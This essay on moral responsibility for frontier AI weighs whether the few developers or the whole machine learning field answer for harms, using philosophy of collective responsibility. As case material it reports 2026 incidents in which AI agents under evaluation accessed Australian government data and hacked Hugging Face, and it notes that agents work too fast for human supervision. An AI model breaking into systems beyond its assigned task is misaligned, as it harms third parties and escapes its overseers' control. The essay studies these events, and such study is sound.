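# Who is responsible for frontier AI: the whole machine learning field or the few companies that build it

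## The question and the two groups it compares

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. They write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Perhaps a dozen organisations train them, most of them companies, though the number depends on how capable a model must be to count. The ideas behind the models come from a far larger group. Tens of thousands of people publish research on machine learning, the study of programs that learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. They work in universities, companies and on their own, and anyone may use much of what they publish.

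When a frontier model does harm, or looks likely to, people disagree about who is responsible. Some blame the companies, which build and sell the models. Others blame the whole field, which supplied the methods and trained the staff. A third position holds both responsible, though not equally. The disagreement matters in practice because laws and fines aimed at a few firms might be enough if the companies alone are responsible. If the field is responsible too, then conferences, universities and research funders also have duties, and so perhaps does an academic who has never worked for a frontier developer.

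### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable values called parameters. The developer starts from published methods and adds some that it keeps secret. For data, it gathers public web pages, computer code, licensed material and examples that paid experts write. It buys or rents compute, meaning thousands of specialised chips that work together in data centres, and its engineers write the software that divides the work among them. The main training run follows many small experiments and can last for months. During this run, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a text, and a procedure compares each prediction with the real fragment and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions, solve problems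 and refuse some requests. The developer then tests the model and decides whether to release it.

Outsiders contribute at nearly every step. Academics publish methods and tests, volunteers maintain open software, millions of people wrote the web pages used for training, and other firms make the chips and often own the data centres. Outside experts may also test the finished model for dangers. But only the developer decides how large the training run will be, what goes into the data, whether to continue after a worrying test result, and who gets access to the model. Its choices are limited by the law and by any terms its investors and suppliers can impose. Most of the dispute is about how much weight to give to the large number of contributors and how much to the small number of people who make these decisions.

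### Neither group has a sharp edge

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains frontier models. The machine learning field is everyone who does and publishes machine learning research. The two groups overlap, because a scientist at a frontier developer who publishes papers belongs to both. The open question is whether researchers who don't work for a frontier developer share responsibility for frontier AI.

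Several kinds of organisation don't fit clearly into either group. A cloud provider that rents chips to a developer, for example, isn't a frontier developer because it trains no models, and it doesn't have to publish research either. But it can refuse to host a training run, which gives it more power than any single academic has. Its classification changes if it also owns shares in the developer or trains its own models.

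Developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are hard to classify for a different reason. They make the same decisions as other developers until release, but afterward they have little control over what others do with their models, much like researchers who have published a paper. Whether they count as *frontier* developers depends on how far a model can trail the best ones and still be considered frontier.

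A university laboratory that depends on a frontier company for funding has ties to both groups. Its members publish openly and belong to the field on any definition, but the company may have chosen the topic, lent the compute and hired recent graduates. The laboratory's responsibility looks like that of other academics if it may publish what it likes, and more like that of a company department if the contract lets the company withhold results.

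### What "responsible" can mean

Backward-looking responsibility means being answerable, and possibly to blame, for what has happened, while forward-looking responsibility means having a duty to prevent harm or bring about a good outcome. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, a paper on how people judge causes, illustrates the difference with a siege in which police marksmen shot a barrister dead. The marksmen and their commanders may bear backward-looking responsibility for the death. Their forward-looking responsibility consisted of the duties they had before it, which included protecting bystanders, relatives and the police themselves. People often earn blame by failing in a duty, but they can also have a duty to deal with a problem they did not cause. A fire brigade, for example, has a duty to put out fires that it did nothing to start.

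Being to blame for something requires more than helping to cause it. *Gone with the Wind*, an article about contamination from genetically modified crops, gives five conditions for backward-looking responsibility: freedom of action, foreseeability, wrongdoing, causality and capacity. Foreseeability, wrongdoing and causality are linked to knowledge, so they are hard to judge when a person knew little about the act and its results. The article's example is a farmer who plants a modified crop that later turns out to be harmful. Basic researchers are often in a similar position because they know little about what their work will lead to.

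Forward-looking responsibility depends more on who can change the outcome. *Justifying the More Restrictive Alternative*, a paper on antibiotic resistance policy, assigns it to groups whose actions can be expected to affect the result, who know this, and who have the capacity to do better. On this basis, farmers might pay a tax on antibiotics and doctors might accept a cap on last-resort prescriptions, without anyone first proving that they did wrong.

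Control matters in both senses of responsibility, though each may require a different amount of it. Van de Poel and Sand note the common assumption that people aren't responsible for what they can't control, then ask which type of control each type of responsibility requires. Someone who had no control over a past release may still have some influence over the next one.

A hypothetical case shows how far apart the answers can be. A university researcher publishes a training method that makes models better at long computing tasks without using more compute. A frontier company combines it with hundreds of other methods in its next model. The company's tests show the model can break into poorly defended networks, but executives release it anyway, behind a filter they know is weak. A criminal gets past the filter and shuts down a hospital's records system.

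The researcher, the company, the criminal and the firm that rented out the chips are all causally responsible. But only the company controlled the release, and it had the test results, while the researcher could foresee little more than that models would improve. The criminal and the company therefore bear the blame, and the researcher bears hardly any.

To prevent the next attack, the company can withdraw the model or fix the filter. But the people best able to design a stronger filter may work in a university department that had nothing to do with the attack, and their ability to help may be enough to give them a duty to do so.

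Small changes to the facts would change the answers again. If the company had published the model's parameters, it could no longer recall every copy, and others would have to do much of the work of prevention, though the company would be just as much to blame. The researcher could not plead ignorance if they had discovered that the method was especially good for break-ins and kept quiet about it.

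The answer also depends a good deal on how one describes the outcome. The political theorist Dennis Thompson makes this point about the Gulf of Mexico oil spill in *Designing Responsibility* (2017). If the outcome is described as "environmental harm", it may be impossible to name any individual as the cause. Names are easier to find if it is described as "failure to take the usual safety precautions in drilling the well". "The harms of frontier AI" is as broad as the first description, whereas a specific one such as "releasing this model behind that filter" favours the view that the developer is responsible. Someone who wants to hold the field responsible would do well to be just as specific, for instance by pointing to the publication of a dangerous method without a warning.

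### Companies, crowds and fields

So far the case has assumed that a company can bear blame. This philosophical claim matters here because one of the two groups is a set of companies and the other is a loose population. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* describes the idea that causal responsibility and blame attach to a group for what it did as a group, and not to the individuals within it.

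The philosopher Peter French gave a well-known defence of this idea for companies in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979). He argued that it makes sense to hold a company accountable only if the company can act intentionally, in a way that does not reduce to the acts of particular employees. He based this ability on what he called the corporation's internal decision structure, which consists of a chart of posts and levels of authority, and rules for recognising when a decision counts as the company's own. Managers may each back a project for private reasons, such as a promotion, while the company's reason for it is found in its policies and documents. French contrasted organisations like this with mere aggregates, such as a crowd.

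Critics replied that this contrast is a matter of degree, and that some aggregates also show signs of moral personhood. The objection is somewhat persuasive here, because a research field is more organized than a crowd but much less organized than a firm.

Christian List and Philip Pettit offered a more general test in *Group Agency* (2011). List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, builds on that work and sets out three conditions for an entity to be "fit to be held responsible", which he treats as necessary and jointly sufficient:

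- *Moral agency.* The entity acts intentionally, can judge its choices as right or wrong, and can let those judgments guide it.
- *Relevant information.* It has the information it needs to judge its choices, or reasonable access to that information.
- *Free choice.* It has the freedom and control that making the choices requires.

These conditions aren't limited to human beings, so an organised group can in principle meet them. List's main example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry that sank in 1987 on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found carelessness throughout the operating company, yet no individual was found legally responsible to a degree that matched the disaster. Counting the company as responsible too may fill the gap that would remain if only individuals could bear responsibility.

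List contrasts this with a freak accident in a town centre. An unforeseeable crush of pedestrians turns into a stampede and people are hurt, though neither the pedestrians nor the police nor the local government did anything wrong. He thinks the pedestrians are too amorphous a group to blame, and that the event is closer to a natural disaster. He also warns that when responsibility seems to be missing, this does not prove that some group must hold it.

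A frontier developer passes most of List's test fairly easily. It has a board, a chief executive and procedures for approving a release, and it holds the results of its own tests. Free choice is the hardest part to establish, because developers can argue that competition forces their decisions. Thompson's answer to such pleas is that officials who say they had no choice usually mean that they did not choose their range of options, like Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. A narrow range limits what they can be blamed for, but they still answer for what they did within it.

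The machine learning field meets the conditions for group agency much less well, because no one can decide on its behalf. Two of the elements of group agency in Pettit (2023) are an authorised voice and a capacity for commitment. The field has neither, because nobody can make a promise in its name and then keep it. A sentence such as "the field supports open research" is best understood as shorthand for what most members think, which is how the philosopher Anthony Quinton, whom List quotes, understood talk about the industrial working class.

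Some groups inside the field are organised, however. A conference can refuse papers and a university can set rules for its staff, and either could plausibly pass the test for its own decisions. Not everyone agrees that an unorganised group escapes blame. Virginia Held argued in 1970 that even a random collection of people can be responsible in some circumstances.

### Many hands, and why the size of the field matters

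Even inside a company it can be hard to say who did what. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, gave this difficulty its usual name, the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, and in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. Thompson favored personal responsibility, under which individuals answer for an outcome insofar as they helped to cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. He rejected two standard alternatives, that the person at the top answers for everything and that everyone answers collectively.

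List wants to hold the company itself responsible, in addition to its members. Thompson accepts that fining an organisation can be useful, but doubts that much depends on whether it is a moral agent, since people bear the penalty and have to carry out the reforms. The difference is tolerable for a frontier developer, because either way there is a firm or its named executives to hold responsible.

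The difficulty is more serious for the field. According to *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Ibo van de Poel and his co-authors define the problem of many hands as a situation in which one can reasonably hold the collective responsible but none of the individuals. That definition assumes a collective that can bear responsibility. If the field is not such a collective, and each researcher's part is tiny, there may be nobody to hold responsible.

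The problem gets worse as more people share the duty. Thompson writes, "If everyone is responsible, no one is likely to do anything about it." Suppose that a hundred thousand researchers share a duty to keep dangerous methods out of circulation. A researcher who holds back a paper bears all the consequences, perhaps losing a job, and changes almost nothing if a rival publishes the same result a month later. *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* adds that people tend to play down the ethical side of acts in which many others take part, so researchers may not feel a duty that they all share.

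This claim is about what people will do, and it leaves open what they ought to do. Thompson gives two reasons for still holding each researcher responsible. First, if one person is excused because someone else would have done it anyway, so is everyone else, and then nobody is responsible for something that people plainly did. He therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient act been present. Second, blame need not be divided into shares of a fixed total. Thompson (2004), in *The Problem of Many Hands*, holds that one official can be more responsible than another without each owing compensation in proportion to their fault. Adding people to a field therefore does not by itself reduce each person's responsibility.

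Thompson's practical answer to the problem of many hands is to assign responsibility for the future. Investigators should study past failures, and then specific people or bodies should take on the job of monitoring the organisation and changing its structure, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they neglect it. These overseers need both independence and knowledge, and Thompson concedes that the two conflict, because the knowledge comes largely from working on the inside. An employee of a frontier model developer can watch a training run but depends on the developer for a salary, while an academic without that tie may have no way to observe one. A university laboratory that accepts money and access from a company can observe more but gives up some of its independence.

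## The case for holding the few frontier developers responsible

Thompson's advice to give specific bodies the job of preventing harm is much easier to follow with a dozen companies than with a hundred thousand researchers. But convenience is a poor reason to blame anyone, so the case for holding the developers responsible has to rest on what they do. The argument is that frontier developers decide what to train and release, that they are best placed to know the dangers, that each can decide and act as one body, and that there are so few of them that a regulator can name them all and hold them accountable. If these four claims hold, the size of the machine learning field does not reduce the developers' responsibility.

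For example, on 18 June 2026 an unreleased model from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, gained access to non-public statistics belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI was evaluating the model at the time and says the model reached no personal health records, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. The company learnt of the breach in August and told the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly available address.

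This case is unusually clear because OpenAI controlled nearly everything that mattered. It built the model and ran the evaluation, and no customer or criminal came between its decisions and the breach. Developers have less control over what customers do with a finished model.

The claim about knowledge needs qualifying, because OpenAI itself did not know about the breach for weeks. Its agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code, and the company found out while reviewing its training incidents. But it must have had the records already, and List's test requires only relevant information or reasonable access to it. Outsiders had no such access. Asawa and Gonzalez, academics who chose not to join a lab, argue in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* that fewer and fewer people outside the private labs understand how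 the most capable systems work or what they can do. A company that runs such agents every day can foresee an intrusion like this one, at least if an agent has got out before.

In October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Sydney, apologised on the company's behalf and committed it to new procedures. Nobody could have done the same for the machine learning field, because nobody is authorised to speak for it. Pettit looks for such an authorised voice in a group agent.

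If blame is not a fixed total, as Thompson argues, developers such as OpenAI can't excuse themselves by pointing to the many other researchers in the field. But this argument doesn't clear those researchers of responsibility. The claim that only developers are responsible needs a further premise, usually that a published method leads to harm only through a developer's free and informed decision. That premise is plausible for a general training technique, but much less so for a paper whose only obvious use is breaking into networks.

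### What 272 experts thought

Expert opinion partly supports holding the developers responsible. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey on this question of 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries. It used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions several times and sees an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons between rounds. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all of them. The questions covered 24 risks, from discrimination and fraud to cyberattacks and AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

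For every risk, the experts scored seven kinds of actor from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). The definition of responsibility had three parts:

- *Obligation* is the extent to which the actor should lead efforts to address the risk.
- *Capability* is the extent to which it has the specialised skills and resources to do so.
- *Causal influence* is the extent to which it causes or contributes to the resulting harm.

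Obligation and capability are forward-looking, while causal influence is closer to the backward-looking sense of responsibility. The experts gave one score for all three, a limitation Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. The results therefore don't show whether a high score means that an actor causes the harm or could stop it.

Developers of general-purpose models got median scores of 4 to 5 on nearly all 24 risks, while affected members of the public mostly got 2 to 3. The panel reached consensus on the developers' scores for most of those risks, meaning that at least 90% of the ratings were within one point of the median and more than half were exactly on it. One expert explained the high scores by saying that developers decide a model's design and default settings, which directly shape its outputs. Another expert, writing about discrimination, disagreed and compared developers to knife makers,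 who will end up selling only blunt knives if the law blames them more than the person holding the knife.

Researchers were not among the seven actors. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's website, lists the actors as general-purpose developers, specialised developers, deployers, infrastructure providers, governance actors, users and affected stakeholders. A university laboratory fits this list only if it also does something else, such as building a foundation model or supplying training data. A conference might arguably count as a governance actor, because that category includes anyone who creates guidelines for AI development. But no expert scored people who publish machine learning research as a group, so the study can't compare the frontier developers with the field or show that the field isn't responsible.

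The panel's make-up would have complicated such a comparison anyway. Of the experts who gave their type of employer, 102 worked at universities, 54 at other research organisations and 9 at frontier AI companies, so the panel might well judge academics less harshly than companies. Saeri and colleagues add that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than most experts, and that more data would not settle disagreements about responsibility because they are largely about values.

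The scores for governance actors are harder to reconcile with the view that developers alone are responsible. Governments, regulators and standards bodies also got medians of 4 to 5 on most risks, though few of them are involved in training frontier models. This is probably because they can make developers behave differently. One expert thought they had even more responsibility than the companies because their job is to protect the public. If the power to change the outcome is enough for a high score, then actors can get one without being few, informed and in control of the model.

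### Where the law draws the line

Lawmakers have mostly used compute to decide which developers to hold responsible. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can add models that fall below the threshold.

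Article 2 exempts from the Act AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. The second exemption applies to companies as well as universities, because it depends on the activity rather than who carries it out. That could matter after an incident like the Medicare breach, which involved an unreleased model in a company's own evaluation. Lawyers could argue about whether a test becomes real-world testing when an agent strays from it into a live government website.

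California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and includes the compute for later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains a model with that much compute is a "frontier developer". The heavier duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 applied to developers that had spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models, and it exempted accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they were doing academic research. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's.

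These laws fit the argument for holding frontier developers responsible, since a researcher who publishes a method but never trains a large model has no duty under any of the thresholds. But they are only weak evidence about moral responsibility. A legislature may leave universities alone to protect research, or because no attorney general could police thousands of laboratories, without thinking that researchers are blameless.

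Compute is also an imperfect measure of danger. An algorithm that gets more capability from the same compute could let a developer build a more dangerous model while staying under the compute threshold. The algorithm's inventor would have no legal duty, and the developer might have none either, unless a body such as the European Commission intervened.

### Who had to answer in 2026

When AI agents began breaking into other people's systems in 2026, parliaments and regulators turned to a few companies for an explanation. An Australian inquiry called the chief executives of OpenAI and of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to appear (AsiaOne, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe*, 2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman declined and sent Kwon, who told the hearing on 6 October, "We should have handled our responsibilities better." Kwon said that OpenAI would notify affected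 parties immediately in future and was reviewing its agents' tests since November 2025 for other breaches.

OpenAI had also begun to monitor models in real time during tests and had warned the government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, as KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reported. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same committee that his company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of Australian government sites. Executives from Google and Microsoft also attended. Kwon supported mandatory disclosure of incidents. He also said that making the technology safe would take "a collective effort", which a company can ask for while still admitting its own fault.

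The July attack on Hugging Face drew the most attention in the United States. *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach* (Solender and Curi, 2026) reported on 10 September that Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, was investigating OpenAI. According to *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026), Hawley gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions and called it reckless that testing had continued after OpenAI detected the behaviour. The title of ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) indicates that Democrats also questioned the company.

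Hawley then chaired a subcommittee hearing on 30 September, where he argued that AI developers should face the same product liability as other manufacturers. Among the witnesses, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) gives the most space to Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that works with AI labs to study their models. Painter asked the companies and the government to publish more about capabilities, safeguards and incidents.

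The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices, opened an investigation of its own. In October it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Each subpoena ran to more than 50 pages and asked for records on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had already suggested that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests hack someone. On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

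Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October under consumer protection law, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. California later filed suit, citing the Hugging Face attack and accusing OpenAI of knowingly developing models without the necessary safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree*.

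*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that the FTC's investigation also covered METR. METR trains no frontier models, but its inclusion does little to support the view that the whole field is responsible, because METR is unusually close to the developers and knows things about their models that most researchers don't.

All this shows that the developers can be held accountable, which is one of the four claims. It gives weaker support to the idea that they *should* be the only ones. A subpoena or lawsuit does not establish fault, and officials tend to pursue whoever they have the power to pursue. The FTC, for example, has power over companies that sell things to consumers. An academic who posts a training method for free would be an unlikely target for a consumer protection case, however much the method contributed to the harm.

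### Many hands inside one company

A frontier developer can employ thousands of people, so blaming the company may only move the problem of many hands inside it. For example, when Kwon was asked why OpenAI's late warning to Australia had not gone straight to ministers, he said that "people were thinking about this as a technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. He named nobody, and quite possibly nobody decided to withhold the information from ministers.

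The agents make it even harder to find a culprit. Painter told the senators that agents work so fast, and in such volume, that people often can't supervise them in detail, and that companies therefore use AI systems to monitor them. When hundreds of agents take part in one attack, as they did at Hugging Face, there may be no employee who watched it happen and could have stopped it.

The usual reply is that a company, unlike a field, can be held responsible without anyone identifying which employee was at fault. Hawley's comparison with other manufacturers relies on this. If a faulty product hurts someone, the maker pays, and the injured person doesn't have to work out which engineer made the mistake. A company also has what French called an internal decision structure, so an investigator can find out who had the authority to approve a test and question that person under oath. Someone at the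 top chose to run more agents than people could watch, and the company is responsible for that decision even if no individual saw what followed.

This reply seems right when a single firm commits a breach. It doesn't resolve Thompson's doubt about who ends up paying a fine, but the firm can at least change its rules afterwards, as OpenAI says it has done.

The reply is much less convincing for harms that come from the race between companies. The Delphi panel ranked competitive dynamics, a race that pushes developers to release unsafe systems, among the five most severe risks. It estimated that, if nobody took new measures, there was about a 17% chance of this race causing catastrophic harm within five years, which could mean more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. No single firm causes a race. Saeri and colleagues point out that a developer that slows down for safety loses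 ground to its competitors, while everyone benefits. Although there are only a dozen companies, together they are an unorganised group, just as the field is.

Frontier developers could organise themselves by agreeing on common limits, but some politicians oppose this. At the September hearing, Hawley rejected proposals that he said would exempt AI companies from antitrust law and let them collaborate, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. There are good reasons to distrust cooperation between powerful competitors. But if the law forbids developers to act together, it is harder to blame them for failing to do so, and the duty to restrain the race passes largely to governments. That is more consistent with the panel's high scores for governance actors than with the view that only developers are responsible.

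### Responsibility and the authority to decide

Making the labs solely responsible may also give them grounds to make all the decisions about their models. If a company alone has to answer for misuse of its model, it will want to choose who may use the model and for what, and it can defend each restriction as a safety measure.

Andy Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, argues that a few private companies are already coming to see themselves as governors of AI. His example is an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen some of its product's answers when users appeared to be training competing AI systems. The company backed down after researchers objected. Konwinski objects less to the decision itself than to the company having "assumed the decision was theirs to make". He accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological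 weapons, but argues that good intentions are no substitute for a system of government.

Asawa and Gonzalez raise a similar worry about the developers' expertise. Policymakers who want to regulate frontier AI need advice from people who understand it, and nearly all of those people work for the companies that the rules would bind. The labs may be sincere about the dangers, but a safety argument can also keep competitors out. Outside evaluation only partly solves this, because the labs still decide who gets access, what the evaluators may examine and how much the public hears about it. The objection is serious because the control and knowledge that make developers responsible also give them their power.

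Defenders of the developer-only view can answer that responsibility and authority don't have to go together. A car maker is liable for faulty brakes but doesn't write the traffic laws. Hawley holds roughly this position about AI. He wants companies to be liable when they design agents recklessly, and he said "No to them writing the regulations" at the same hearing.

Some developers also ask for others to have the final say. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the US government to have the power to halt development of a model too powerful to contain easily, and for outside evaluators to work inside the companies, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Accepting such a power is a real concession, but Amodei set out these priorities for Congress himself, which is the sort of influence that worries Hawley.

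OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further, proposing that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and keep to them until researchers can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Altman hoped that everyone could agree to this "as a field". Few organisations other than the frontier developers train models near such limits, so the "field" that would set them seems to consist mostly of those developers.

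The reply to the authority objection works well for backward-looking responsibility, because a court can make a company pay for a breach without giving it new power. It works less well for the duty to prevent harm, because prevention requires control over other people. In practice, the developer has to run the filters, suspend accounts and turn down customers. The heavier its liability for what users do, the more reason it has to turn away anyone who looks risky, which could include independent researchers who probe models for weaknesses. Hawley's proposal would ease this pressure somewhat by making companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment.

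Both essays propose remedies outside the companies. Konwinski wants a research commons with access to state-of-the-art models and enough compute to work at the frontier, though he concedes that it could not match the largest labs' budgets. Asawa and Gonzalez want lasting public-interest institutions, funded by governments, industry and philanthropists, that would train independent experts and study frontier models under rules the labs do not control. Such bodies would weaken the developers' monopoly on knowledge and perhaps reduce their control. They would also take on some of the responsibility, because the ability to train and test frontier models is what makes the developers answerable now.

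## The case for holding the whole machine learning field responsible

People who want to hold the whole field responsible start from the fact that frontier developers didn't build their models alone. The field supplies the methods, trains the people who join the companies, gives their work prestige and holds expertise that the public lacks. Someone can accept one of these grounds and reject the rest.

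One reason to hold the field responsible for harm already done is that it supplied the methods. Researchers published techniques, developers used them, and some of the resulting models did harm. But researchers don't control what a company does with their papers, so this argument depends on whether people can be to blame for contributing to something they didn't control.

Training students brings academics closer to the companies. A professor decides which students to admit, what to teach them and whom to recommend for a job, and may know where a student is going next. Graduates choose their own employers, but a department controls its curriculum and is responsible for the omission if it teaches students to train large models without ever mentioning misuse.

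The machine learning field gives companies prestige through accepted papers, prizes, citations and invited talks. Prestige helps a company recruit, because ambitious graduates want to work where admired research happens. The field has more control over prestige than over anything else it gives developers, since no company can force reviewers to admire a paper. Conference impact statements and boycotts are attempts to use this control. Having this control supports the view that the field has a forward-looking duty to stop rewarding careless work, though a company that can offer high salaries and huge amounts of compute may not care much about losing prestige.

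### What experts owe the public

The best argument that the field has a forward-looking duty rests on its expertise. If someone collapses in the street, a passing doctor has more of a duty to help than other passers-by, because the doctor is there and able to do something useful. Machine learning researchers are in a similar position when a government asks for advice on a new kind of model, or when they notice a danger that others would miss.

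The duty can cover harm from systems that work as intended. Suppose a programmer writes an algorithm that recommends videos to keep people watching. It learns what each person likes and shows them more of it, and over time people stop seeing opinions they disagree with. The programmer never meant to damage public debate. If failing to foresee harm were always a good excuse, experts would be better off not looking for it, and the public could seldom check the excuse, because judging what an expert could have foreseen takes expertise. An expert's duty therefore plausibly includes a reasonable effort to foresee harm.

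One programmer often sees only a small part of a system, while many experts who pooled their knowledge could foresee much more. This is a reason to hold the profession as a whole responsible. People also choose to enter a profession, and its powers come with obligations. However, machine learning is only loosely comparable to a profession like medicine, because nobody needs a licence to publish machine learning research and no professional body can strike off a researcher for misconduct.

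Giving experts too much responsibility is also dangerous. Being able to change how AI develops doesn't give anyone the right to choose its direction, and Konwinski's complaint about companies that act as governors would apply to academics who did the same. Experts can avoid this problem if their duty is mainly to inform people, by explaining how the technology works and pointing out likely side effects while there is still time to act. Employees of frontier developers often have the most to tell. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, could testify to the US Senate in 2021 about what the company knew of its algorithms' effects because she had worked there. University researchers usually know less about a particular model but are freer to speak.

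### Blame for contributing without control

In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that people who intentionally participate in a wrong with others are accountable for what the others do as a group, regardless of how much difference they themselves made. He calls this the Complicity Principle. Kutz therefore rejects two assumptions that most people make, that they answer only for what they control and only for harms to which they made a difference.

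The key idea is participatory intention, an individual's intention to do their part in something collective. If one friend buys wine and another buys cheese for a picnic together, each purchase makes sense only in light of the shared goal, and each friend can say "we had a picnic." In *Complicitous Accountability*, Kutz (2000) argues that the airmen who bombed Dresden are all accountable for the firestorm because each took part intentionally, although no single airman made a significant difference to it.

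Kutz also has a case that resembles university research on AI, recounted in Pauer-Studer's *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (2018). Miriam, a pacifist, works in a university laboratory on technology that will probably end up in weapons, and the US Defense Department pays for the work. Miriam says that she only works in the lab, but Kutz replies that her activities make no sense unless she has the funder's goal in view.

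Pauer-Studer thinks this reply depends too much on psychology, because some people deceive themselves so well that they feel no tension. She would instead ask whether Miriam's description of her job is coherent given the rules and aims of her institution. On either account, an academic whose laboratory depends on a frontier developer has more to explain than one who posts a paper publicly.

The principle is much harder to extend to the whole field. In *Problematic Accountability* (published online in 2010), a later chapter of the book, Kutz considers environmental damage that results from many people's separate behaviour. Polluters aren't jointly trying to pollute, so the usual basis for his principle is missing. Most machine learning papers are similar, since their authors aren't jointly trying to produce a frontier model, let alone release one carelessly. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity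 in collective wrongdoing*, broadens the principle so that *knowing* participation is enough. That would bring in more researchers, if publishing a method counts as participating in what a company later does with it.

Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin avoid this difficulty by starting from contribution instead of intention. Their 2017 summary of their book, *On complicity and compromise*, defines complicity as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to a wrong that someone else commits. People who carry out the wrong together are more than complicit, because each bears full responsibility. People whose involvement has no causal effect are less than complicit, however unpleasant their associations.

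The definition limits the case against the field because a person can be complicit only if someone else did wrong. If a developer trains and releases a model with proper care, a researcher who helped cannot be complicit, whatever harm follows. Critics who want to blame the field for frontier AI must first say what somebody did wrong, such as releasing a model behind a filter they knew was weak.

The blame for a contribution depends on several factors, which the web essay *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* condenses into a formula:

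blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

*Responsibility* combines how voluntary the act was with what the person knew about their contribution and its wrongness. *Badness* is how bad the main wrong was. *Contribution* covers how essential the help was, how close it was to the harm, whether anyone could undo it, and what part the helper played in the planning. *Shared purpose* is how far the helper wanted what the wrongdoer wanted. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes a great deal but bears no blame, because the act wasn't voluntary, which makes both terms of the formula zero.

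No one can measure these quantities, so the formula is useful mainly for showing which facts matter. Control over the final decision isn't required. The essay gives the example of a researcher who improves a facial recognition algorithm. She contributes to harm downstream without taking part in it, and she may or may not be to blame.

### A doctoral student in 2016 and in 2026

Knowledge makes the biggest difference in such cases, as a variation on the earlier hospital case shows. This time the researcher is a doctoral student who finds a way to train neural networks in half the time and publishes it with the code. The developer's filter is still weak, and the criminal still carries out the attack. The case has two versions, which differ only in whether the student publishes in 2016 or 2026.

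In 2016 the student would probably test the method on image recognition or translation. Some writers were already warning about very capable AI, and it was obvious that better image recognition would help surveillance. But nobody could buy access to a general-purpose model that writes software and carries out long tasks, so the student had little reason to expect AI agents to break into computer systems. By late 2026 AI agents have broken into Hugging Face and government systems, and senators have held a hearing about it. The student also knows that frontier developers read the literature for ways to save compute.

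Under Kutz's principle, the answer is much the same for both years. The student wants a doctorate and perhaps a good job, and does not intend to join in a careless release. A connection to the company would change the answer. If the developer paid for the project in order to use the result in its next model, the student would be in roughly Miriam's position in either year. The date matters more under Lawson's version, because only the later student could be said to participate knowingly.

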